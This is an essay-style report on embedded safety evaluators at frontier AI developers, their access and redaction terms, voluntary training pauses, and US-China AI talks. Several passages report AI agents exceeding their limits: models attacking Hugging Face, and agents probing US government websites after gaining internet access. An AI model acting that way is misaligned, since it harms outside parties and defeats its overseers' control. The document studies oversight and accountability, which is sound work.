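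The usual outside tests could not have caught this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, while the incident arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a finished model.

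### From promise to pilot

Anthropic's promise was unilateral and unconditional. The evaluators were to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called on governments to make other frontier developers match the pledge.

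Altman's answer came much faster than OpenAI's first safety framework had, and it used nearly the same words as Amodei's essay, so Anthropic's pledge very probably prompted it. But OpenAI also had its own reasons, since its models had attacked Hugging Face and outside scrutiny was an obvious way to reassure people.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser than Anthropic's or Altman's, because an auditor can work for a company without having anything like an employee's access.

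On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun admitting a team from METR, the group that introduced the idea of safety frameworks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. If that reading is right, a rival's pledge led OpenAI to promise a great deal, but the accord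 then gave it an easier commitment to meet.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope of access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
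| Who may publish | METR, with no company veto over its conclusions | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Power to redact | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

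Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the evaluators at Anthropic have no veto. The two OpenAI columns are based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the terms Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. All three evaluators are allowed to say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions.

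METR will also work at OpenAI, to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

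The rules on conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The team also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The publication rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee who knows that OpenAI has broken a safety rule may not want the company to be told before they can discuss it with the team.

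Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could otherwise exploit. But if assessors find that the company broke a promise, the public needs to know, even if the company has since fixed the problem.

Anthropic has already used its power to redact. METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says in the report that Anthropic freely let it share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

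That reason is plausible, because others could use a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research to accelerate their own. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, learning how close a rival is can also tempt a team to cut corners. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. They have to rely on METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

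Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give a complete, unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a partial remedy. The committee can see any findings withheld from the public, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Less is public about the other large American developers. Before Anthropic made its pledge, Google and Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before answering. The exercise shows that four competitors will accept the same evaluator for at least a month.

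Google has since piloted a different kind of check, which uses cryptographically secure environments to make test results for proprietary models more trustworthy (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). This could help outsiders trust a score, but a score is little evidence of whether Google's staff follow its safety rules. Demis Hassabis had already called in July for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models independently, according to PYMNTS (*Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Such a body could also test models from companies that would never invite evaluators in.

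xAI has the least to show. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but not xAI. Elon Musk did back Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Backing a call costs very little, though, and xAI's release of Grok 4 in breach of its own draft thresholds is a reason to want somebody else to check its conduct.

### What an evaluator inside a company can check

An outside evaluator can sometimes find mistakes without working inside the company. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response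 as a negative answer.

METR concluded that the evidence did not support Anthropic's claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on this evidence alone. But it accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response. METR did roughly what a good referee does for a scientific paper, using documents and some non-public material.

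Evaluators with inside access can compare a company's promises with its records. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are only a first step toward that standard.

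Precise promises are much easier to check. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said its monitoring system would aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. An evaluator with the logs could count how often each step happened on time.

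How much evaluators learn also depends on who chooses what they see. Suppose a developer makes 20 large training runs in a year and breaks its own rules in two of them. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, and one who examines ten at random has a 76 percent chance. If the developer picks the runs, the chance may be zero. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest run. Starting there is sensible because the most powerful models are likely to be the most dangerous, but it leaves the other runs unexamined.

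A dishonest developer would be harder still to catch. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, METR admitted that its practices would not hold up against a company trying to game the review. The British and American experts who visited Soviet laboratories in 1991 had the same problem. Hiding something for months requires many people to keep the secret, so an evaluator who is in the building every day has a better chance of discovering it than a visitor, but only if the evaluator can talk to those people.

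Outside evaluators cannot answer every question by reading a company's files. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence on AI-driven research, even when they could see all of it. An evaluator can verify that a developer ran a promised test, but it cannot verify that passing the test makes the model safe, or how the developer will behave when the promise becomes hard to keep.

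Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors fails on this last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

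METR can still embarrass Anthropic. It has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate and disclosed how much was redacted, and expelling it would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation. The risk of embarrassment gives a company that wants to look responsible a reason to behave well. It has much less effect on a company that has stopped caring about its reputation or thinks it is about to win the race.

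None of this helps with a developer that does not admit outside evaluators. Outsiders can test any model it releases, and can study an open-weight model in great detail, but they cannot see how it trained the model or what it runs internally. If admitting evaluators became normal among careful developers, refusing would become a warning sign that customers or governments could act on. For now, evaluators mostly provide evidence about the companies most willing to be checked, which are probably not the ones their rivals worry about most.

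### Promises to slow down

Verification also affects whether developers dare to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably did so too. This offer is conditional, like the promises in Appendix A of its safety policy, and "would expect to" is weaker than "will". Someone would also have to show that Anthropic's rivals had paused. Evaluators inside two companies can help with this, but they cannot confirm what other developers are doing.

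On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter addressed verification, the missing condition in Anthropic's offer, because no company can safely match a pause that nobody can check.

Amodei adopted the word "pacing" in September, using it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without stopping training altogether. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could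 do.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. The first is to place evaluators inside every frontier company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that those governments comply. A single company can carry out only the first step on its own.

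In November Amodei proposed a law that would cover all frontier AI companies in the United States. It would require them to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic voluntarily took some first steps towards the proposed rules, and it delayed its own next model in the same month.

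### OpenAI stops twice

By then OpenAI had paused some of its work twice. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

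The pause was partial. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Still, OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. The new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. These precautions are real, and their direct value does not depend on what rivals do.

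OpenAI also stood to gain from a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

The second pause came in September, amid reports that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says that a research model had gained limited internet access. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that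 developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

No rival is known to have stopped during either pause. A few days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped their usual roles, and that neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic's November delay came after OpenAI had resumed, so their announced pauses appear not to have overlapped.

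OpenAI announced its pauses too late to give rivals much chance to match them. It told the public about the two-week August pause after it was over, and news of the September pause came only days before it ended. A company that wanted others to slow down too would have to announce a pause in advance, say what would end it, and let somebody check. OpenAI was mainly repairing its own safeguards, and secrecy did not harm that work.

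The pauses may have had a slower effect. Less than four weeks after OpenAI's August announcement, Amodei, whose company had seen no need to pause, called for the whole industry to slow down. In his essay, he cites the speed of progress and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons, not OpenAI's example. But a leading rival had just shown that a company could stop some of its training and survive, which must have made the call easier to make.

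### How much time one company can gain

A company that slows down alone can do so only until someone overtakes it. If it is L months ahead of its nearest rival and slows to a fraction f of its old pace, while the rival keeps going at full speed, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − f) months

If the leader has a six-month lead and slows to half its old pace, the rival catches up in 12 months. In that time the leader does what would once have taken it six months, so it gains six months for safety work. If it stops completely, the rival catches up in six months, and the gain is again six months. However the leader spreads its slowdown, the time it gains before losing first place equals its lead.

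This explains why Amodei wants coordination. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and no developer appears to have a lead that long. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because followers learn from leaders and may slow down when there is less to copy. Gan's model also has rivals partly slowing down when one laboratory does. But unless that effect is large, a laboratory that slows down alone can gain months of extra time, and gaining years would require laboratories to slow down together.

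### Objections to a common rule

Critics can fairly ask why companies that want to slow down are waiting for a law. Amodei replies that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle. His reply explains why companies might wait to make agreements with each other, but not why they would wait to act alone. OpenAI didn't need permission to stop training for two weeks, and neither did Anthropic to admit METR. Both companies could also publish much more precise conditions for their next pause than they have so far.

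Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December report by Axios. The suspicion has some basis, because risk reports and secure workspaces for evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a general slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead.

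The details of the plan partly weaken this objection. A waiting period that applies only to a much stronger model holds back the leading developer and lets others catch up. Monitoring that uses a fixed share of computing power takes the most from the biggest users. Much would depend on where Congress set the threshold, since a low one would burden start-ups that pose little danger. A rule can also do good when a company wants it for selfish reasons. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though DuPont hoped to profit from replacing CFCs.

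The hardest objection is that China may not join. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gain would again be limited to the American lead. Amodei wants to protect that lead by keeping the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, while the United States seeks a safety agreement. These two aims conflict. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties persuaded countries to join partly because joining ended the penalties. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no such reason, so China would have to join for the sake of its own safety.

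### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always remain under human control.

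Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Without a written record, each government can remember the promise as it suits them, and neither can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

The talks settled very little about verification. The announced results include no inspections of data centres, no exchange of evaluators and no agreed limit on training for inspectors to check. An incident channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a runaway system in one country attacks computers in the other, but it depends on each government reporting its own accidents honestly. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and they would presumably have given Washington the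 same false explanation through such a channel.
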